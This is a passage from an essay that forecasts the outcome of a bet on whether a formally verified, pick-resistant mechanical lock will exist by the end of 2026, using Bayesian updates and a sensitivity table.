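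The better method asks how likely the silence would be if the lock were going to succeed, and how likely if it were not. Assume that a relevant project would have begun within those six months with probability 0.8 in the cases where the lock eventually succeeds, and 0.3 in the cases where it doesn't. Now imagine a thousand possible futures as they looked in 2024. The lock succeeds in 200 of them, and in 40 of those no project has begun after six months. It fails in the other 800, and in 560 of those no project has begun. An observer who sees no project must be in one of those 600 futures, and the lock succeeds in 40 of them:

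(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.04 / 0.60 ≈ 6.7 percent.

That fits Goldhaber's "below 10%", although he gave no starting figure and may have reasoned differently. If the 0.3 is right and he started at 20 percent, he must have thought a successful lock had at least a 69 percent chance of an early start. If he started at 12 percent, a 43 percent chance would have been enough to take him below 10 percent.

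The 6.7 percent depends heavily on the assumptions about timing.

| Change to the assumptions | Estimate after six quiet months |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| Early start in successful cases: 0.5 instead of 0.8 | 15.2% |
| Early start in successful cases: 0.95 | 1.8% |
| Early start in unsuccessful cases: 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 5.3% |
| Early start in unsuccessful cases: 0.5 | 9.1% |
| Goldhaber hears of only 70% of the projects that begin | 12.2% |
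| Estimate before the silence: 7.7% instead of 20% | 2.3% |

The chance of an early start in successful cases matters most. It could reasonably have been put below 0.8, because Goldhaber and Omohundro had recommended waiting for better tools, which would partly explain a quiet first six months. But Goldhaber also wrote that many projects with money from ARIA and other funders "should serve as tests" of the approach, so he wasn't looking only for a lock. The absence of any physical project in that wider group is stronger evidence than the absence of a lock workshop would have been.

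Goldhaber co-wrote both the list and the larger paper, so he was also well placed to hear of a project. The 70 percent in the table therefore looks too low for him, although it might be about right for an outsider.

### The bet in early October 2026

The bettors appear to have said nothing in public about the wager since then. As of 21 July 2026, the exchange under *Provably Safe AI* ended with Goldhaber's lowered estimate and a reply from Hatfield-Dodds, who looked forward to seeing how the bet would resolve. Nobody seems to have announced a formally verified mechanical lock or a registered attempt to build one. This is good evidence that none exists, but not proof, because a small or private project could easily escape notice.

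The people most likely to build such a lock, including the teams in ARIA's revised programme, have been working on software. The best-known new lock of the year, from Works by Design, came from outside this group. It came close to meeting the physical half of the bet, because copies existed and experts tried to open it. But it had no formal proof, so it could not have qualified even if Lock Noob had given up.

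Less than three months remain before the first deadline, and a forecaster can now replace the five steps of 2024 with a shorter calculation. Assume a 2 percent chance that some team has a nearly finished design that it hasn't announced. Assume also a 40 percent chance that this team completes the proof and three matching copies by 31 December. With the earlier figures for the pickers, the result is

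0.02 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 0.4 percent.

If the chance of a hidden project is 10 percent, which seems far too high, the answer is still only 1.9 percent.

The method that produced 6.7 percent gives a similar result. Suppose a successful lock would have shown some public sign by now with probability 0.95, and the unsuccessful cases would have shown one with probability 0.35. The long silence then lowers a starting estimate of 20 percent in 2024 to 1.9 percent, and a starting estimate of 7.7 percent to 0.6 percent. The calculation must start from the 2024 figure because the longer silence includes the first six quiet months, and starting from 6.7 percent would count them twice. Even assuming a constant monthly chance, which ignores the missing preparations, gives only about 2 percent.

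An estimate below 1 percent is therefore reasonable. Goldhaber risked 1,000 dollars on his side of the bet, which at 0.4 percent is worth about 42 dollars, ignoring the neutral result. Anyone who still gives the lock 20 percent in October 2026 must either know of a project that others don't or be forecasting a different event.

The most likely different event is a lock that arrives late. If AI systems keep improving at proofs, somebody could be many times more likely to make a verified lock by 2030 than by this December, and the silence since 2024 doesn't rule that out. But if three matching copies with a valid proof don't exist on 31 December 2026, Hatfield-Dodds wins that day and the extra year for the pickers never begins. Goldhaber would still lose 1,000 dollars if somebody finished a perfect lock in January 2027. Raemon would have to make a decision only if somebody claimed to have met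 the deadline and the proof, or the three copies, were in doubt.
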